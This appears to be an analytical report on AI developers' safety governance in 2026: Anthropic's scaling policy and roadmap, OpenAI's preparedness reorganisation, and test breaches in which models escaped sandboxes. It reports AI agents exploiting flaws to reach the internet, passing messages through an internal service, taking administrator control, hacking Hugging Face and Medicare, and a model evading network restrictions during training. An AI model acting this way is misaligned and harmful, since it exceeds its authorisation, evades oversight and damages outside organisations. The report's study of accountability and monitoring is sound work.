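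An internal setting switched off both the blocking and the record of alerts, so nobody saw any warnings. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from the company's own staff or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

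The company found the gap only after publishing its February 2026 report, so the chief executive and the RSO had approved the report without knowing that the filters had been off for about nine months. An RSO can't personally check every setting, so the approval depended on the information they were given. But the duty to report on safeguards every few months did lead the company to disclose the failure publicly, which it might not otherwise have done.

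### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if, for example, it observes or expects AI progress to go twice as fast as before and automated research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

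Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and points out that Anthropic had just placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain.

Anthropic promises a full outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits important information. It is unclear whether this promise applies when the company as a whole has met the threshold but no single model has. Deciding such questions is one of the RSO's six duties.

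### Twelve goals and their results

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of planned safety improvements. The company describes the goals as targets it will openly grade itself against, rather than hard commitments. Each goal has a date, so the Roadmap also records the tasks Anthropic foresaw. The table combines the current list with *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions.

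| Goal | Original target | Changes | Position on November 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| First phase of a project to simulate work under extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
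| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None | Achieved |
| Policy roadmap for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Recorded as complete on July 8 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants combined | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished October 6 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Narrower rule on public updates, July 10 | Retired October 19, partly short of its intended extent |
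| Strengthen security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Data centre and platform security added October 19 | Open |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators embedded in companies | December 15, 2026 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | None | Open |

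Only one goal, the proposal on embedded evaluators, was due in December 2026. With three weeks left, Anthropic had not recorded it as met. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but the company had not counted the essay towards either of its open policy goals.

The red-teaming result has the most detailed public evidence. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with people in bug bounties who had tried the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bug bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and as of October it had not published the fuller account it promised.

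Anthropic postponed the extreme-security project only ten days before its deadline. It had decided to use the staff and money for more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring greater benefits. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. These seem like good reasons, and publishing them made the postponement look deliberate rather than like an oversight. The policy roadmap is harder to judge, because Anthropic recorded it as complete a week after the target date without stating when it had finished the work.

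Claude's Constitution is a public document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The goal included checking samples of training data against it, assessing how models behave, and testing those assessments on models that staff had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic did all three, but did less of the testing than it had intended. It also stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. "Partly met" would have been a clearer label than "retired", although readers can infer this from the company's explanation.

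Neither the Roadmap nor the archive names a person or team responsible for any of the twelve goals. All full-time employees can read an unredacted Roadmap, so Anthropic may assign owners internally, but outsiders can hold only the company as a whole accountable. Anthropic could probably name owners without revealing secrets, just as it named the people who drafted and reviewed the 2025 pilot report.

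The Roadmap also covers little routine work. It has no separate goal for keeping filters switched on across every platform, or for isolating test environments, which was the task at issue in Anthropic's 2026 test breaches. A developer could therefore meet every goal on such a list and still leave an essential routine task undone.

### Using a model before its audit is finished

In the archived goal on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic promised to assess the alignment of significantly more capable models before releasing them publicly. But the RSO "can (and usually will)" allow temporary deployment to the company's own staff before this audit is complete. Anthropic then had to finish the audit and seek approval again "within a reasonable period of time", and its Risk Reports would examine the decision.

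This is a waiver that Anthropic announced in advance. Publishing it is better than granting it quietly each time, but the word "usually" makes early use the normal case, and "reasonable" sets no deadline for the audit. The later check is also not very independent, because the RSO who allowed the early use helps approve the Risk Report that examines it.

There may be practical reasons for the exception. Anthropic warned that techniques for studying a model's internal workings could take longer than the time available before its first release, and staff may learn about a model's faults by using it. But the waiver is hard to treat as minor, because Anthropic identifies AI systems used heavily inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of catastrophic sabotage in its policy. Such systems could manipulate how the company trains later models and the evidence it uses to assess their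 safety. If an audit comes after deployment, the company is exposed to this risk until the audit is finished.

When Anthropic retired the Constitution goal in October 2026, it also removed the promise to finish these audits from its list of current goals. It still plans systematic alignment assessments under its main policy and says it will publish more about its thinking. The August report includes a section on Anthropic's review process before internal deployment. But Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for its legal duties has no binding provisions on internal deployment. A firm deadline for the audit, with approval from someone other than the RSO for any extension, would address much of this concern.

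### Late tests in 2024 and a dropped commitment in 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tests of autonomous work named in the policy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
- Some tests left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
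- In one area, it had not designed the tests to give the required safety margin, which would have raised the alarm while a danger was still a sixfold increase in scale away.

Anthropic thought that all four posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the three-day delay, and the company said the extra time had improved the tests. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe, and a checklist would still show the test as complete.

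The company responded by tracking the missing techniques systematically, but it also relaxed its rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and stopped requiring the sixfold margin. It argued that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both arguments are plausible. Still, it matters who rewrites a rule after a company has failed to meet it, and the RSO and the chief executive, who propose such changes, are also the people embarrassed by the failure.

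In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. At the time, it organised its safeguards into these levels, with stricter protections at each higher one. Under the promise, by the time it built a model that needed ASL-3 protections, for example, it would have defined the tests for whether a later model needed ASL-4.

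Anthropic removed this promise in version 2.1 of the policy, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels and that the promise would have added unnecessary complexity. It committed instead to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This is less demanding, because a company can reconsider its thresholds without designing any tests.

Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the tests for ASL-4 would probably have been due within weeks of the change. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the promise to avoid missing it, but it is an example of a developer removing a foreseen task shortly before anyone could have called it late. The policy's changelog records the removal, but Anthropic's web page about policy updates mentions only the replacement, so readers who relied on that page would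 not have known about the removal.

### Are these plans or promises?

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Kaplan telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan was probably still the RSO, in which case he was publicly defending the removal of a pledge he would have had to enforce.

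Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, argues that the company broke promises that others had relied on, making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also credits the company with announcing the change before acting against the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped draft the 2025 pilot report, supported the new version. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and that Anthropic should have ambitious goals instead.

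In his more detailed analysis, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so he concludes that it depends mainly on trust. After reading the August report, he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he had been wrong to be sceptical, because the company had disclosed a lot of information that it did not have to share, some of it alarming. These judgements are compatible, because the new arrangement may tell outsiders more about what Anthropic does while placing fewer limits on it.

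Anthropic's main argument for public goals is that they act as a "forcing function". Many of the goals require different departments to work together, and each department has other priorities. A published date gives them a shared reason to finish. Anthropic believes its earlier policy had this effect on the ASL-3 protections, which the company put in place.

The Roadmap provides some support for this. Anthropic started two security research projects around the target date and finished red-teaming almost three months early. But it chose the goals, set the dates and graded most of the results itself, and nobody knows how quickly it would have done the same work without publishing anything. Its annual outside review covers whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not the quality of the work.

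Anthropic doesn't think every important task needs a public deadline. After finishing the data-retention report, it began a major project to change how it keeps customers' data, but chose not to set a goal for it because it thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but outsiders now have no date by which to expect the project to be finished.

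## OpenAI: from one risk team to a separate lead for each risk

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release a model after hearing from a group of senior staff. The company has no equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. For most of the time since 2023, a team called Preparedness assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI divided this work by kind of risk, with a separate lead for each. Press reports and the company give conflicting accounts of whether the team still exists.

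### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

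Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by human experts. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the protections against each one and the risk that remains. The SAG can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

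| Who | Job | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who test | Run the tests and write the reports | None under the framework |
| SAG | Judges the reports and recommends what to do | Can recommend against it but cannot block it |
| Chief executive or a designated person | Decides, accepts any remaining risk and funds the safety work | Makes the final decision |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees the decisions and can demand reports | Can reverse the decision |

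The framework clearly identifies who is accountable for the decision to release. That person must also provide staff and money for the safety work, so a chief executive who approves a release with unfinished tests can't easily blame someone else for a lack of resources.

The framework is less clear about who must make sure the tests get done. It doesn't specify which team or manager produces either report. The SAG oversees how the company carries out the framework "in partnership with" the head of the safety organisation. Schuett warned that splitting top responsibility in this way can dilute it.

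The SAG isn't fully independent either. The chief executive or a designated person appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive or designated person can also make decisions without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". This prevents the SAG from delaying an urgent decision by failing to answer, but a chief executive could also approve a release without waiting for its advice and arguably still be following the framework.

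The board committee can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require it to review decisions before a release. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's first members but had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that leadership will get its way even if the SAG or the board objects. It also criticizes the framework for requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk without specifying how certain OpenAI must be that they do, and for having outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks it necessary. The previous version promised independent audits, but the essay says OpenAI ignored that commitment. It calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

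The framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in one case, when another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework doesn't require the board to approve a decision that relies on competitors' risks, so the chief executive presumably decides.

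### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In the section on allocating responsibility, OpenAI names two of its companies and the board of the Irish one, but no individual or job title. It also promises regular legal and compliance reviews, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment.

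The section on updating the document is more specific. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness and several other executives can propose changes, but the legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI must assess the document at least once a year, show material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish them within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework also promises a yearly review, but it doesn't say who has to start one.

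A state can sue companies that a developer's framework doesn't name as responsible. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, neither of which appears in the framework's section on allocating responsibility. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, while the framework covers compliance with California's newer AI law.

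The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

### Three heads in three years

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 it moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Candela left the post in the spring of 2025. Obsolete learned of this from his LinkedIn post saying he had become an intern on a healthcare team.

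OpenAI did not immediately replace him. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread preparedness work over several teams. These teams dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, so OpenAI had divided the work by stage instead of by type of risk.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, about ten months after Candela left. By the end of July it had reorganised the work again, and Scandinaro moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

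OpenAI had therefore already spread the work over several teams without a head before it looked for one. The search suggests that the 2025 arrangement lacked something, although the company may just have wanted a senior specialist as its models became more dangerous.

The turnover is a problem in itself, because a head who stays for five months may not see even one planned task through, and each successor has to find out what the last one promised. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was working on it.

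OpenAI's earlier safety teams were also short-lived. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded a team that studied whether the world was ready for human-level AI. Given this history, outsiders understandably suspected the worst about Preparedness.

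### Disbanded or reorganised?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and then, on August 18, added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

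The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that senior staff now handle the work by subject. Nobody appears to have lost their job. The dispute is about whether the team still exists now that its head has moved and the company has divided up its work. OpenAI could settle this by publishing who is in the team and who leads it, but the answer matters less than what the leads have the power to do.

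Whom the leads answer to also matters. The Financial Times reported that they sit inside existing teams, and The Next Web raised the concern that these were the teams shipping the product. If Jain alone sets the leads' priorities and decides on their promotion, they are fairly independent of the product teams. If a product manager also directs them, they may, like the head of evaluations in the imagined release, only be able to try to persuade someone else to wait. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with either arrangement.

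Jain's position was also new to outsiders, since OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom the leads reported, according to The Next Web. Her predecessor as head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation. Another August article, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes Mia Glaese as the company's "safety lead". She and Jain may well have different jobs, but a journalist or regulator would have to find out which of them to ask about a missed test.

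### Who answers for the combined risk?

Having a lead for each subject makes sense partly because few people understand both pathogens and computer networks well enough to judge the tests for each. Minard and Mellendorf similarly argue that nobody knows enough to own all of a company's AI risk. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. A lead who works alongside the engineers is more likely to hear that someone has changed a filter or postponed a test.

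xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a similar plan. In a draft safety framework in February 2025, it said it intended to name a risk owner for each area, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. It promised a finished framework within three months, missed that deadline in May and published the document in August. The plan for owners did not ensure that xAI finished even the framework itself on time.

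The main weakness of dividing the work by subject is that some dangers involve several subjects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods. Such a model might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that contain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. The cyber lead might concentrate on attacks against outsiders, while the biology lead assumes that the test environment is secure. All three leads depend on that environment, but none of them is clearly responsible for it.

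The three subjects match the main categories of the Preparedness Framework, but the governance framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the spokesperson named no lead for either. OpenAI has many people working on alignment, so somebody probably handles loss of control. Still, loss of control is the category closest to what happened in July, when models in a test did things nobody had authorised.

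Jain is the natural person to be responsible for the combined risk, since all three leads report to her. The SAG could then check her conclusions, and the chief executive would decide. This could work at least as well as the old arrangement if her job explicitly includes combining the three assessments and looking for what they leave out. If she mainly manages the three specialists, the company could still miss a danger that spans their areas, even if each of them does excellent work.

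The Hugging Face attack happened before the reorganisation, when Scandinaro was still in charge of Preparedness, so it is not good evidence for the old arrangement. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. But it is unclear whether Scandinaro had any authority over the research environment, so the attack isn't strong evidence against having a single head either.

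### Decisions after the reorganisation

In August OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, a model it thought might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped many Astra and cyber research projects until they met a tougher security standard.

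OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires roughly 20% more computing power, The Next Web reports. From August 7 OpenAI required the system whenever Astra used tools, and it later required it for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models. A lead for one subject could hardly make every other team use that much more computing power, so somebody with authority over the whole company must have approved it. OpenAI has not said who made the August decisions.

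On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

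On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These decisions strongly suggest that someone at OpenAI could stop a model after July. The August pauses are weaker evidence because they followed a public attack, when the company was under pressure to act. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is stronger evidence because OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a planned release. That problem concerned alignment, which is not one of the three subjects with a named lead, so either the arrangement covers more than the spokesperson described or someone more senior than the leads made the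 decision.

OpenAI also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The halt followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research project's model within 35 seconds of receiving a stop command. Project teams therefore don't have to remember to build their own off switch. But the system only helps if someone has the authority to give the command and is willing to do so.

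In November OpenAI arranged more independent checks, by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

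In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors will study models, training and safeguards. None of the four is assigned to check whether every safety task has an owner, though they may well notice a task without one.

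### The new framework has not appeared

On August 18 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It planned to involve outside organisations. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to make this standard practice.

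By early December OpenAI had apparently published neither. OpenAI's news page *Safety* lists nine posts between October 7 and November 9, including one on Control Room and one on an updated guide to model behavior, but no new framework. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for capability limits that all developers would share. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement.

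So nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the new framework will name anyone, or whom. The most recent description of the process is vaguer than the old framework. In November, OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG's job is to review the reports for every deployment the framework covers.

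In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nearly 17 months later, it classified Astra as Critical while it was still rewriting the framework.

OpenAI did pause some of the work on Astra, and *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards for Critical models, so the company may have kept its promise to specify them first. The framework update was only an expectation, and OpenAI may have learned things from Astra that it could not have written down earlier. But it had no Head of Preparedness for about ten of those months, and the framework never made anyone responsible for starting the update. OpenAI could fix this in the new version by making one job holder responsible for the next update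 and setting a deadline for it before the next threshold is likely to matter.

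## The 2026 test breaches: safety work shared between developers and contractors

Between April and July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of real organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see the full extent of their models' abilities, so the isolation of the test environment was the main protection for everyone outside it. The developers knew this before the tests began, so they had foreseen the need for isolation.

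OpenAI ran the environment from which its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches began in environments run by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for security risks. OpenAI also had a breach at Irregular, and some press reports confuse that breach with the Hugging Face attack.

The table shows what the companies have disclosed about five duties.

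| Duty | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the environment | OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Confirm the isolation | OpenAI says it tested the environment, but not who did so | Unclear; neither company noticed the open connection | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Watch the test | Security staff, without the monitors that read models' reasoning | Nobody in real time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
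| Stop the run | On-call staff gave advice; unclear who decided | Anthropic stopped all cyber tests on July 23; unclear who could have stopped a run earlier | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; Google says the model stopped itself |
| Tell those affected | OpenAI, on July 20 | Anthropic, on July 27 | Not disclosed | Google says it made sure the three companies knew |

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

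OpenAI's models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the agents exploited unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet and used the service to exchange messages. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test.

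OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and an owner can't be expected to know about a flaw that nobody has found. But agents had been misusing the same service since May, and OpenAI's staff noticed signs of it at least three times:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
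- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

By July 8 the agents were on the internet again.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although others in the company had seen it. OpenAI has not disclosed whom the May team told or who approved the restart on July 7. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test on June 27 or only given advice. If they could have stopped it, they misjudged the danger; otherwise, someone else should have been making the decision.

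Press accounts that the model was not being monitored are partly right. OpenAI confirms in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But other security tools did raise alerts, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Another monitor might not have helped much if staff had again decided that the test could continue.

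Hugging Face itself discovered the attack and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask if the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, after a new alert, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face. It then began shutting down the models. The authority to do this is less useful if nobody has a complete list of where the models are running. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

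METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes all three warnings.

### Anthropic's three misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the breaches involving Irregular.

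Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into a company's application. The first and third models recognised that their targets were real, but only the third stopped.

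Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and also calls it a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These could be different failures. Irregular may have left the connection open on purpose while Anthropic thought it was closed, or both companies may have wanted it closed and someone made a mistake in the setup. Anthropic doesn't explain what each company believed or which one was supposed to check.

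It does list measures that could have prevented the breaches, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs while they ran. Either company could also have reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards, but a spot check of a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). Checking the connection beforehand could have revealed the problem regardless of what Claude went on to do.

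Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and two of the affected organisations, but could not immediately reach the third. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they might never have found out without the review.

### Meta, Google and the contractor's reply

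Meta blamed the contractor, Irregular, saying that its misconfiguration had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, CTV News reports. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach in August, on the day Mann's article appeared.

Meta chose the contractor and supplied the model. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's rule, it could delegate the work of isolating the test but not the accountability for it, even though it may well be right about who made the mistake. Meta has not said whether anyone on its staff checked Irregular's setup.

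Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Google said it saw no need to announce this publicly because the model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays reports by the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal. Google also said the model stopped in all three cases. This is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show that any person was in a position to stop it.

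Irregular replied in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and that one of its invented companies shared a name with a real domain because of "human oversight". It said its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. It added that the real site lacked several common security measures, that clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

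Irregular also argued that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable, but it makes it even more important that the developer and contractor agree on which tests have access.

The two companies' accounts also differ on how many tests were at fault. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Martin (2026) reported on August 7, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that a spokesperson called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not say whether other clients were affected.

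By then Irregular already knew about Google's breaches. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) says that Irregular had told four developers in late July, but Google's case did not become public until September. Anthropic's account, however, suggests that in its case the developer informed the contractor. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's account to August 14 and notes that the account gives no total number of breaches. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called Irregular's account "marketing spin".

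Irregular said it had waited for its clients to comment first, and it may have owed them confidentiality. But as the contractor, it was best placed to see that the cases were connected. Because it left disclosure to each client, nobody was responsible for telling the public that several developers' tests had the same fault.

StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, describes Irregular as a company of about 35 people and one of the few that specialise in advanced tests of this kind. Its open connection therefore affected several developers at once, which made it one of Sagan's common-mode errors. Developers hire outside testers partly to check their models independently, but Irregular itself does not seem to have had an independent check in these cases.

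### The Medicare notification, day by day

The slowest notification was about a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The table uses Australian dates and draws mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account of documents released in parliament. Press reports usually date the break-in to June 18, which is the date in Universal Time.

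| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
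| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office has heard by about this date | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out when it reviewed past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring might have shortened this delay, but a person responsible for notifying victims couldn't have done so before learning of the breach.

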